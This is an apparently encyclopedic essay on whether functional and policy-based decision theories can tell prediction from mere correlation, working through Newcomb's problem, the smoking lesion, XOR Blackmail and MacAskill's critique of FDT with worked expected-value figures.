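# Whether functional and policy-based decision theories can separate prediction from mere correlation without an arbitrary cutoff

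## Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and two theories of choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will follow from her choice. In most versions, the agent multiplies the value (the "utility") of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adds the products to get the act's expected utility, and picks the act with the highest total. Philosophers disagree about which probability to use. The disagreement hardly matters in ordinary life, but it does matter when a choice is a sign of some state of the world that the choice does not cause, because the agent then has to count that link or ignore it. Some newer theories, including functional decision theory (FDT), count certain links of this kind and ignore others. Critics, chiefly the philosopher William MacAskill, object that there is no principled way to separate the two. The dispute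 grew out of two older puzzles, Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why the probabilities have to vary with the act. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. This is dominance reasoning, which favors one act over another because it turns out better in every possible state of the world. The student goes wrong because studying raises his chance of passing. Dominance reasoning is reliable only where the act makes no difference to which state obtains, and there is more than one view of what "makes no difference" means.

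### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99 per cent accuracy has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing, and then went away. The agent knows all of this except the forecast.

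| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If 99 people in 100 took both boxes, a predictor who always forecast two-boxing would be right 99 per cent of the time without any skill. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, therefore requires the predictor to be equally accurate for people who take one box and people who take both. He also requires that nothing the agent knows about herself, including how her deliberation is going, changes her estimate of that accuracy.

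Under those conditions, the argument for taking one box rests on expected payoffs. If the agent takes only the opaque box, the predictor has probably foreseen it, and her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, the opaque box is probably empty, and her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. These figures are the evidential values of the two choices, meaning the payoff she should expect on learning that she had made each one. At these stakes, one-boxing would still have the higher evidential value if the predictor were only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

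The argument for two boxes starts from the fact that the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. Let p be the probability that it contains the million. Nothing the agent does now can alter p, so taking the opaque box alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 plus $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore better by $1,000 whether the box is full or empty. A defender of this argument may fully expect to find the opaque box empty and still hold that she should take both, since she would then get $1,000 instead of nothing.

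People disagree about what to choose in Newcomb's problem. Nozick tallied the first 148 letters that *Scientific American* readers sent in about it, and reported the results in Gardner's 1974 column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the letter writers, 89 favoured taking only the opaque box, 37 favoured taking both, and the rest favoured cheating or rejected the set-up. Philosophers had not reached a consensus after 57 years of debate either, according to Neal, who favours taking both boxes against any realistic predictor.

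### The smoking lesion

Many of those letter-writers thought the case for two boxes repeated the student's mistake. Dominance applies only where the probabilities of the states are the same whatever one does, they said, and the probability that the box is full differs between one-boxers and two-boxers. Nozick had set out this restriction on dominance in his original essay and then rejected it. In the 1974 column he explained why with a story about a disease.

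Nozick describes a man who knows that his father was either S or T. S died young of a painful inherited disease and carried a gene that causes both the disease and a tendency toward scholarship. T did not have the gene. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to one in professional baseball, but he reasons that choosing it would show that he has the scholarly tendency, and so probably the gene, and so probably an early death ahead of him. He therefore chooses baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". Men who choose scholarship are more likely to have the disease than men who choose baseball, but the man's choice of career cannot change who his father was. Nozick concludes that anyone who rejects dominance in Newcomb's problem must explain how it differs from this case. He also warns those who, like him, accept dominance that an easy case cannot by itself settle a hard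 one, because whatever makes the hard case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently.

The smoking lesion is now the standard case of this type. In an imaginary world smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes people both to want to smoke and to develop lung cancer, so smokers get cancer far more often than non-smokers. An agent who would enjoy smoking must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether she has the lesion. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) gives the case payoffs that match Newcomb's problem. Smoking is worth the equivalent of $1,000 and escaping cancer the equivalent of $1,000,000. Cancer develops in 99 per cent of people with the lesion and 1 per cent of people without it.

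The correlation between smoking and cancer also depends on how strongly the lesion inclines people to smoke. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people have the lesion, and that 400 of them smoke, compared with 100 of the 500 without it. Then 397 of the 500 smokers (79.4 per cent) get cancer, as do 103 of the 500 non-smokers (20.6 per cent). Valued as news, refraining is worth 0.794 × $1,000,000 = $794,000, while smoking is worth 0.206 × $1,000,000 plus the sure $1,000, or $207,000. If everyone with the lesion smoked and nobody else did, refraining would be worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, the same values as in Newcomb's problem.

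Almost nobody finds refraining intuitive here, because giving up a harmless pleasure would not remove the lesion. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) introduces a version with a gene specifically for readers who don't find two-boxing intuitive, because intuition favours causal decision theory most in such medical cases.

### Conditioning and intervening

Two theories of choice correspond to the two ways of reasoning. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects one expects to be best. Write a for an act, s for a state of the world, and u(a, s) for the utility of doing a when s obtains. With Σ for the sum over all the states, each theory has an agent maximise one of these quantities:

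EDT: Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

CDT: Σ P(s | do(a)) × u(a, s)

P(s | a) is the ordinary conditional probability, P(s and a) divided by P(a). In the population above, P(cancer | smoke) is the share of smokers who get cancer, 0.794. P(s | do(a)) is the probability of s if someone intervened to bring about a. Defining it properly requires a causal graph.

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, in which no path of arrows leads back to where it started. In the graph for the smoking lesion, arrows run from the lesion to smoking and to cancer, and from each of those to the agent's utility. No arrow joins smoking and cancer. The lesion is their common cause, and statisticians call the resulting correlation confounding, as Sjölander (2026) points out in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. In the graph for Newcomb's problem,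 the common cause is the agent's disposition at the time the predictor examined her. Arrows run from this disposition to her choice and to the prediction, and another runs from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box.

When two things are correlated only because they share a cause, the correlation disappears once the cause is held fixed. Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* gives the example of ice cream and sunscreen, whose sales rise and fall together because both depend on the weather. The weather screens off sunscreen from ice cream, meaning that for someone who already knows the weather, neither sales figure is further evidence about the other. The lesion screens off smoking from cancer in the same way. Among the 500 carriers, 99 per cent of both smokers (396 of 400) and non-smokers (99 of 100) get cancer. Among the 500 non-carriers, the rate is 1 per cent for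 both groups. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, anyone who knew exactly which disposition the predictor had found would learn nothing more about the box from watching the agent choose.

The agent herself lacks this knowledge, and so her choice remains evidence for her. (If she could feel the craving that the lesion produces, she would have the bad news before she lit up and smoking would add nothing to it. This is the "tickle defence", by which some evidential theorists argue that EDT permits smoking after all.)

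Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, explains how to compute an intervention on such a graph. One sets the choice node to the act in question, recalculates the probabilities of everything downstream, and leaves all other probabilities unchanged. Because the act has been set by hand, its usual causes no longer determine it, so one can picture the intervention as erasing the arrows that lead into the choice node.

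In the smoking lesion, this intervention erases the arrow from lesion to smoking. The chance of having the lesion stays at one half, so P(cancer | do(smoke)) and P(cancer | do(refrain)) are both 0.5. Smoking then has an expected value of $501,000 and refraining $500,000. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who initially thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty calculates the same two figures, $501,000 for taking both boxes and $500,000 for taking one. A different starting probability would change both figures by the same amount, so the difference would still be $1,000.

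The do(a) formula is only one way to write CDT. Stalnaker's *Letter to David Lewis* (1980, written in 1972) proposes using the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this, that would happen". Stalnaker observed that an act can be evidence for a happy state without helping to bring it about, and that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for doing it. His proposal also handles mixed cases, such as a man who thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a gene causes both. Only the first possibility should count against smoking, but the conditional probability counts both. Most later versions of CDT also rest on conditionals about what would happen, as Gallow argues in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, and they agree in ordinary cases.

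*Conditioning and Intervening*, by Glymour and Meek, makes the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory look smaller. It traces much of the dispute to whether an agent conditions on an event or on an action that brings the event about. Stern builds on this by treating the agent's options as interventions. The agent can then use the evidential formula and still get the causal verdict, because an intervention to smoke is no evidence of a lesion. On this view, the theories differ over where a choice enters the causal graph.

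### Why some one-boxers would smoke

In these simple versions, an agent who follows EDT takes one box and doesn't smoke, while an agent who follows CDT takes both boxes and smokes. Many people want to take one box and smoke. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that no rational agent can consistently do both, and the parallel between the cases makes it easy to see why.

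| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Disposition that the predictor examined | Lesion |
| Choice | Two boxes or one | Smoke or refrain |
| Sure gain | $1,000 in the transparent box | Pleasure worth $1,000 |
| Prize that the choice does not cause | $1,000,000 in the opaque box | Escape from cancer, worth $1,000,000 |

Comparing average outcomes does not support the combination of one-boxing and smoking. One-boxers end up richer, but non-smokers in the lesion world end up healthier, so the same comparison would favour refraining. A better test is to ask what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. Sjölander proposes to judge decision theories in roughly this manner, by the results of enforcing a theory across a whole population, for instance through education. If all 1,000 people in the lesion world refrain, 500 of them still get cancer, and each person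 has given up $1,000 without lowering their risk. If 1,000 people are taught to take one box before they meet the predictor, and the predictor keeps its accuracy, they average $990,000, against $11,000 for 1,000 people taught to take both.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about a single agent. A follower of CDT would accept a binding commitment to take one box if it took effect before the prediction, because it would raise her chance of getting the million. She would turn down a binding commitment not to smoke, because it would not improve her chance of survival. So the two cases differ even by CDT's standards.

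It is less clear what the difference proves, since both tests let the agent act before the forecast. Barnett reports the causal decision theorist James Joyce's reply that it may well be rational to become a one-boxer ahead of time, but that an agent already standing in front of the boxes still does better by taking both. To justify one-boxing at that point, a theory has to treat the prediction as varying with the choice even though it was made earlier. Barnett, who takes one box and would smoke, thinks the prediction does vary in the relevant sense, because a reliable forecast tracks whatever the agent decides, whereas a lesion does not.

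The graphs alone don't support this. In each of them, the choice and the prize are effects of a common cause, and neither affects the other. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem also leaves out how the predictor works. In the version Barnett uses, a psychologist makes the forecast, and for all the agent knows, he relies on her childhood history, her responses to inkblots, or a gene that predetermines her choice. If he relied on such a gene, he would be basing his forecast on something very like a lesion. Anyone who wants to take one box and smoke must therefore find a difference between the cases that isn't in their common-cause structure.

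Functional and policy-based theories try to separate prediction from mere correlation by changing what the agent supposes when she compares her options. Causal decision theory (CDT) has her suppose only a different act. Functional theories have her suppose a different output of the algorithm that produces her choice, and policy-based theories have her suppose a different policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to each decision problem she may face. Their defenders hold that, under these suppositions, the prediction in Newcomb's problem changes along with the act, while the lesion in the smoking case stays the same.

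## How functional decision theory tells a prediction from a mere correlation

FDT tells an agent to choose the output of her decision algorithm that would be best, counting everything that depends on that output. Her algorithm is the procedure that takes in her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. FDT's account of prediction starts from the fact that this procedure is abstract, so more than one physical system can carry it out, just as many calculators can carry out the same addition.

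### Subjunctive dependence

When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. Their example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither calculator affects the other, but someone who sees 7,336 on one screen can be almost sure what the other shows, and it would be odd to imagine one giving a different sum while the other stayed the same. The calculators don't need a shared history either, since humans and aliens who never met could each have discovered arithmetic and built one.

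Suppose next that a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator shows. Her note depends on the calculator causally, and also subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the output had been different. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. Now suppose the Paris calculator is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. The two colours are merely correlated, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

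In Newcomb's problem, they assume that the predictor builds some representation of the agent, such as a mental model, notes on paper or a computer simulation, and takes her forecast from it. If the agent is deterministic and the representation is perfect, the two must agree, as the calculators must. Errors in the representation weaken the dependence without removing it. A lesion contains no representation of anybody's reasoning, so Yudkowsky and Soares class its link with smoking as merely statistical. (It is a harder case than the pink calculators, though. The two colours match by luck, whereas smoking and cancer go together reliably because they share a cause.)

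Levinstein and Soares (2020) adopt the term in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. They say that different implementations of the same mathematical function have identical results for logical rather than causal reasons, and that this remains so when an agent supposes a different result. But they also use the term more broadly, saying that the state of the world can depend on the output of an agent's algorithm even when nobody else is running that algorithm.

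The twin prisoner's dilemma is the clearest case of subjunctive dependence, and it involves no predictor. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations.

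A follower of CDT reasons that her choice has no effect on her twin's and that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. She defects, her twin does the same, and each leaves with $1,000. A follower of EDT cooperates because her cooperation would be evidence that her twin will cooperate too. A follower of FDT also cooperates, but she reasons that she and her twin are following the same procedure and so will reach the same conclusion. She therefore gets $1,000,000 if she cooperates and $1,000 if she defects. Yudkowsky and Soares worked on FDT at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) says that an FDT agent chooses the output with the best effects across all instances of her algorithm, which in this case are the two twins.

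The agent in this story supposes that her algorithm reaches a different conclusion, not that she has a different algorithm. Strictly, this is impossible, since a deterministic function can return only one value for a given input. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible, and FDT's defenders admit that they have no full theory of how to reason with counterpossibles. The twin case also rests on the stipulation that the two algorithms are the same, or close enough.

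### From timeless decision theory to the FDT graph

FDT developed from an older proposal, Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), which adds nodes for the results of computations to ordinary causal graphs. Yudkowsky argued for these nodes using an example with another pair of calculators.

In Yudkowsky's example, a calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are both about to multiply 678 by 987. A person who hasn't done the multiplication learns from a trustworthy source that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she thinks the two equally likely. She then inspects both machines and learns their complete physical state. In an ordinary causal graph, this knowledge would make the two displays independent, so the probability that both will show 669,186 would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But she should put it at about 0.5, because working calculators will agree. The graph therefore needs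 a node for the answer itself, with an arrow to each display. This node represents her uncertainty about a calculation she hasn't carried out, and Yudkowsky does not mean that numbers physically act on the calculators.

He then gives the agent's own decision a node of the same kind. If the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, her choice and the copy's choice both depend on this node. If the predictor is merely very accurate, he draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction. He argues that changing her computation would change the prediction, but not vice versa. He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and says that graphs of this type may be the wrong tool.

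FDT keeps the node and evaluates options by intervening on it. Let F be the output of the agent's algorithm, given her beliefs, her graph, her utilities and her observations. With the notation used for EDT and CDT above, the agent maximises this quantity:

FDT: Σ P(s | do(F = a)) × u(a, s)

The formula differs from CDT's only in that the agent intervenes on F instead of on the act. Levinstein and Soares summarize the rule as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action", though the theory still ends up recommending an act. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, but they think the two versions differ only in problems with several agents.

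In the FDT graph for Newcomb's problem, F is at the top, with one arrow to the agent's act and another to the prediction. A third arrow runs from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box, and the act and the contents together determine the payoff. CDT's graph has a similar shape, with the agent's disposition at the top, but a CDT agent intervenes one level lower, on the act, which doesn't change the prediction.

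Setting F to "one box" makes the agent take one box and raises the probability that the opaque box is full to 0.99. Setting F to "two boxes" makes her take both and lowers that probability to 0.01. The expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as in evidential decision theory, so she takes one box.

A common objection is that an agent who follows FDT can work out that she will take one box, so she is already about 99 per cent sure that the million is there and should take the extra $1,000 too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that her confidence rests on the output she expects from her algorithm. To consider taking both boxes, she has to suppose a different output and, because the predictor is accurate, a different forecast and probably an empty box. She can reason this way without believing that a signal travels back in time to the predictor.

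### What FDT leaves out

The same formula recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem, but only because the graph is different. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the lesion determines whether the agent likes smoking, and therefore whether she runs a function that starts from a liking for smoking or one that starts from a mild dislike of it. The graph therefore has an arrow from the lesion to the act, but no arrow between the lesion and the output of either function, because a function returns the same value for the same inputs whoever runs it. Setting the output to "smoke" therefore doesn't change p, the probability of a lesion. The expected gain from smoking is p × $1,000, or $500 if p is one half, rather than the full $1,000, because the function she is setting controls her act only if she has the lesion.

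Yudkowsky's earlier version of the case better explains why the correlation shouldn't affect the decision. He imagines a gene that makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also makes them chew gum, which protects them slightly. Among carriers, 89 per cent of those who chew gum die of an abscess, compared with 99 per cent of those who don't. The gene also gives carriers a different decision procedure from everyone else's. If that procedure returned "avoid gum", all carriers would avoid gum, and avoiding it would no longer be a sign of good genes. A carrier who avoids gum in the hope that this means she lacks the gene is imagining that the procedure gives one answer in her and another in every other carrier.

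Both cases are awkward, however, because the agent has to choose without knowing what she wants or how she decides. Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion "badly confused" and advise philosophers to stop using it. They add that it is unfair to EDT, since in a population of consistent EDT followers nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation.

They prefer a case called XOR Blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of two". An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter. In the letter, the predictor asks for $1,000 and explains that it was sent because exactly one of two things is true: either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. The agent receives the letter and must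 decide whether to pay.

On EDT, she should pay. Given the letter, she expects to lose $1,000 if she pays, since that means there are no termites, and $1,000,000 if she refuses, since that means there are. The tickle defence does not help, because the correlation remains even if she knows her own desires perfectly.

An agent who follows FDT asks what depends on her algorithm. The letter does, since the predictor consulted a forecast of her response before sending it. The termites do not. Let t be the probability of termites. Levinstein and Soares calculate the two options as follows:

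Pay: −$1,001,000 × t − $1,000 × (1 − t)

Refuse: −$1,000,000 × t

Refusing is better by $1,000 whatever the value of t. This calculation subtracts $1,000 for paying even in cases where no letter would have come. The result is slightly different if we work out what happens to each kind of agent in each kind of house, with a predictor who never errs.

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Agent who would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
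| Agent who would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

On this count, the payer is worse off only when her house is sound, so refusing gains $1,000 × (1 − t) and is better unless termites are certain. The table also shows that paying changes the circumstances in which the letter arrives but not the number of infested houses.

CDT also recommends refusing, but the two theories differ on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the agent refuses and does have termites. Under CDT, if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and would have lost another $1,000, so an infallible predictor would have made a mistake. Under FDT, if her algorithm had output "pay", the letter would never have come. FDT can therefore count one correlation with the agent's choice and discard another, perfect correlation within the same problem.

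### The appointment book and the blue-eyed agent

In all these examples, the arrows are fairly easy to place. The twin runs the agent's algorithm, Newcomb's predictor has a model of it, and termites have nothing to do with it. The arrows are harder to place when a predictor is accurate without modelling the agent.

An apparent earlier draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* does not allow for such a predictor. It says that good predictors use the same or similar decision procedures as the people they predict, and it infers from the accuracy of Newcomb's predictor that she must be running an algorithm closely correlated with the agent's. The journal manuscript, which is more careful, assumes that the prediction in Newcomb's problem depends in some way on the agent's algorithm and does not infer this from the predictor's accuracy. It also discusses two predictors who need not have any model of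 the agent.

In the Death in Damascus problem, Death has perfectly predicted where the agent will be tomorrow and plans to meet her there. He may know nothing about how she thinks and just look her up in an appointment book that lists where everyone will be each day. According to Levinstein and Soares, Death's location still depends on her algorithm, "regardless of the means he employs", provided that he is reliable. If the agent regards the book as a reliable guide to where she will be, she should hold that it reads "Damascus" because her decision procedure's output is to stay there.

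The second is a predictor in Newcomb's problem who goes by eye colour. Suppose that 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes. The agent has blue eyes and knows that the predictor looked at nothing else. Levinstein and Soares say that she will see no dependence between her algorithm's output and the forecast, and will take both boxes. (William MacAskill's objection to FDT uses a similar predictor, who goes by nationality.)

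The eye-colour case as it stands is too easy to show much, because EDT and CDT also recommend taking both boxes. The agent can infer that the predictor forecast two-boxing and left the opaque box empty, and her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast. She will get $1,000 if she takes both boxes and nothing if she takes one. The predictor fails Neal's requirement of equal accuracy for both kinds of chooser, since among blue-eyed people he is right about everyone who takes two boxes and wrong about everyone who takes one.

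The case becomes a real test if the agent doesn't know her own eye colour. Suppose there are 1,000 people, half with blue eyes and half with brown. The predictor predicts that everyone with blue eyes will take two boxes and that everyone with brown eyes will take one.

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue eyes (opaque box empty) | 5 | 495 |
| Brown eyes (opaque box full) | 495 | 5 |

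This predictor is right about 99 per cent of one-boxers and 99 per cent of two-boxers. The evidential values are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, the same as with a predictor who runs a simulation. But if eye colour doesn't depend on the output of the agent's algorithm, the probability of a full box remains one half whatever the output. One-boxing is then worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. An FDT agent therefore takes both boxes from this predictor and one box from the simulator, although the two are equally accurate.

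Reliability therefore cannot distinguish the appointment book from eye colour. Suppose every blue-eyed person took both boxes and every brown-eyed person took one. A predictor who looked only at eyes would never make a mistake. The argument about the book implies that his forecast would depend on the agent's algorithm, because he is reliable and his method doesn't matter, but the argument about eye colour implies that it would not. Levinstein and Soares must mean more by "reliable" than a good record if they are to keep both conclusions.

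Levinstein and Soares's remark about why the book reads "Damascus" suggests how to tell a prediction from a mere correlation. The entry is there because of what the agent's algorithm returns, which is not why anyone has blue eyes. But whether this is true of the entry depends on how the book was written. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the story, the entries come from an accurate prediction of the agent's decision procedure, so the book is just a record of predictions. If the writer had copied the entries from a table of eye colours, they would depend on the agent's algorithm no more than eye colour does. If he had filled the book in at random and been lucky so far, its entries would match people's movements only as the pink calculators match each other. Levinstein and Soares don't say where their book came from, so the case is underdescribed.

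One way to make the idea more exact is to imagine changing the agent's code. In the forum post *Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory*, a prediction depends on an agent to the extent that it rests on correlations that would survive a change in her source code. If she had run different code from the start, a writer who modelled her would have written a different entry, and the book would still match her behaviour. Her eye colour would have stayed the same, so it might well not have matched her behaviour. This test separates the two cases as Levinstein and Soares want. (*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes randomised trials for a similar purpose.) But FDT's formula supposes a different output from the code she already has, not different code. One commenter on the forum post objects that the agent does not choose which algorithm to have, only what her fixed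 algorithm returns. Giving her other code before the forecast is an ordinary causal change, and it is not obvious that the two suppositions have the same consequences.

In a note to the eye-colour example, Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that FDT needs a more general theory of when a prediction depends on an agent's algorithm. They add that, because FDT uses causal graphs, an agent can partly infer these dependencies from her conditional probabilities.

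This works in the original eye-colour case. Once the agent knows that her eyes are blue, her choice and the forecast are independent, and she has no reason to draw an arrow between them. It doesn't work when her eye colour is hidden if she considers only the choice, the forecast and the payoff, because their conditional probabilities are the same as in the ordinary Newcomb problem. She could add eye colour to her model and notice that it screens off her choice from the forecast. But the entry in Death's book also screens off the agent's choice from Death's location, since anyone who has read the entry learns nothing more about where Death will be from watching the agent.

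The two cases thus have the same pattern of conditional independence. They differ in the direction of one arrow, which runs from the algorithm's output to the book's entry but not from the output to the agent's eyes. Timing cannot settle the direction here, as it often does in ordinary causal reasoning, where causes come before their effects. Both the entry and the eye colour were there before the agent chose, and Levinstein and Soares say that subjunctive dependence is not sensitive to time. Yudkowsky's rule is that the arrow runs from one thing to another if changing the first would change the second. This gives the right direction, but to apply it one must already know what would change what.

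Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this too. They write that the computer scientist Judea Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but that nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. The formula takes the graph as an input. Levinstein and Soares maintain that the right graph is clear in every problem they discuss, and it is clear for the twin and the termites. It is much less clear for a psychologist who forecasts partly from a person's eyes and partly from how that person argues.

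## The argument that the line is arbitrary

Most people who predict others are closer to that psychologist than to a perfect simulator. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, posted on LessWrong in 2019, the moral philosopher William MacAskill argues that FDT has no good way to handle such predictors. FDT counts a non-causal correlation only if it depends on what the agent's algorithm returns. MacAskill objects that very few real predictions would pass this test, and that no sharp boundary separates those that pass from those that fail.

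### Predictors who don't run the agent's algorithm

Yudkowsky and Soares justify one-boxing by assuming that the predictor has a copy or a representation of the agent's algorithm. MacAskill points out that a predictor can foresee the agent's choice without either. The predictor might know only whether she is Scottish or English, and that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. He might know how she has acted before. Or he might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is her favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave the box behind.

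The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate either. At the usual stakes, one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever his accuracy is above 50.05 per cent, so guesses barely better than a coin toss are enough to create a Newcomb problem.

MacAskill's first objection is that FDT recommends taking both boxes in most Newcomb problems, even though the intuition in favour of taking one box was supposed to be a reason to adopt FDT. Most ways of predicting an agent's choice don't involve running or representing her algorithm. In those cases, on the natural reading of FDT, the choice and the prediction are merely correlated, so FDT gives the same advice as CDT.

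He considers some ways out. FDT could count predictors whose algorithms are merely similar to the agent's, but a man who knows only that she is Scottish has nothing similar. A defender could insist that the forecast subjunctively depends on her decision all the same. MacAskill replies that nobody can check this without an account of what would change if the algorithm's output changed, and that until someone supplies one, FDT is "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". Finally, a defender could accept two-boxing in these cases, as the researcher Abram Demski suggested to him. MacAskill thinks this gives up too much, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to turn on whether the predictor had run a simulation. (He would rather keep CDT and use it to judge dispositions as well as acts.)

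The forum post *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) suggests a different reply, that accurate prediction needs a model. But someone who saw a calculator show 76 for 34 + 42 last week could forecast the same result today without knowing that it adds, and the eye-colour predictor was right 99 per cent of the time with no model. A person who is nearly always right about strangers facing a new problem plausibly does have something like a model of them. That would make MacAskill's examples less common among very accurate predictors, but it would not help with mediocre predictors, who are enough to create the problem.

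### The Scottish agent

Nationality is MacAskill's best-known example, but it is weak as he states it. Suppose that 80 per cent of Scots and 20 per cent of English people take one box. The predictor fills the opaque box for every Scot and leaves it empty for every English person. The table gives the evidential value of each choice. The last row is for an agent who was adopted abroad and knows only that she was born in one of the two countries, and it assumes equal numbers of Scots and English people.

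| What the agent knows | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She is Scottish | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She is English | $0 | $1,000 |
| She is one or the other | $800,000 | $201,000 |

If the agent knows her nationality and knows that the predictor used nothing else, she learns nothing new about the box from her choice, just like the blue-eyed agent, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. An English agent would not get the million by leaving the $1,000 behind. All three theories agree here, so the case does not count against FDT in particular.

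The theories give different recommendations only in the last row, as they did when the agent's eye colour was hidden from her. In that row, EDT recommends taking one box and FDT recommends taking both.

Whether FDT has then lost its motivation depends on what the motivation was. Someone who takes one box because one-boxers end up richer has the same reason to do so here, and MacAskill is right that FDT will disappoint her. But the same reason would have her give up smoking in the lesion world. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from binding commitments doesn't support one-boxing here, because a follower of CDT has no reason to commit to one-boxing in advance if the forecast will depend on her place of birth. Sjölander's test of enforcing a rule across a population gives the same result. If the predictor sticks to his rule, 500 Scots and 500 English people will average $500,000 if they all learn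 to take one box and $501,000 if they all learn to take both. By these two tests, FDT is right to treat nationality like the lesion.

Demski, whose comments on a draft appear beneath MacAskill's essay, distinguishes evidential from functional Newcomb problems. In an evidential problem, the agent's choice is evidence about what the predictor did, while in a functional one, what the predictor did depends on the output of the agent's algorithm. MacAskill assumes that FDT ought to recommend taking one box in every evidential problem, but Demski replies that FDT's supporters may want this only in the functional ones.

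In some problems, an outcome depends on the agent's decision procedure even though her choice gives her no new evidence about that outcome. The standard example is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. An agent who can see the million learns nothing more about it from her own choice, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares say she should take only the box with the million, because the predictor decided whether to fill it by forecasting what she would do if she saw it full.

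| | Forecast depends on her algorithm | Forecast does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Her choice is evidence about the box | Opaque box, predictor simulates her | Predictor uses her nationality, which she doesn't know |
| Her choice is not evidence about the box | Transparent boxes, predictor simulates her | Predictor uses her nationality, which she knows |

The division shows that FDT's verdicts on nationality are consistent with its verdicts elsewhere, but it gives no rule for assigning a new case to a column. Demski concedes that FDT seems to recommend taking two boxes more often than one would like, and mentions toy versions of the theory that go wrong when the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. Demski proposes treating such cases as extra requirements for the eventual account of what depends on an algorithm. That is a sensible way to design a theory, but people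 who shape the account to deliver the verdicts they already favour can't also use it to justify those verdicts.

### Where a national tendency comes from

Even the nationality case is hard to classify as prediction or mere correlation once one asks why Scots and English people choose differently. Demski imagines that 10 per cent of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that this is connected with why one particular Scot takes both boxes. If her reasoning had led her to take only one box, the other Scots who read the tale might have reasoned the same way.

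Suppose the predictor forecasts that every Scot will do whatever most Scots do. If 55 per cent of Scots take both boxes, a different output from the fairy-tale readers would lower that figure to 45 per cent and reverse the forecast. One-boxing would be worth $1,000,000 to her and two-boxing $1,000, so under FDT she should take one box. If 70 per cent take both boxes, the same change would leave 60 per cent and the same forecast, so she should take both. The predictor knows only that she is Scottish in both cases, yet FDT recommends different choices.

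*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* discusses Scots who take one box because they follow something like FDT. It concludes that they should take both and collect $1,001,000 each, because the predictor responds to which algorithm they have, not to what it returns. This is correct if the predictor will keep believing, whatever Scots do, that they take one box. But if his belief comes from records of what Scots have done, and they all run the same algorithm, then an output of "two boxes" would also have appeared in the records, and each of them would get $1,000.

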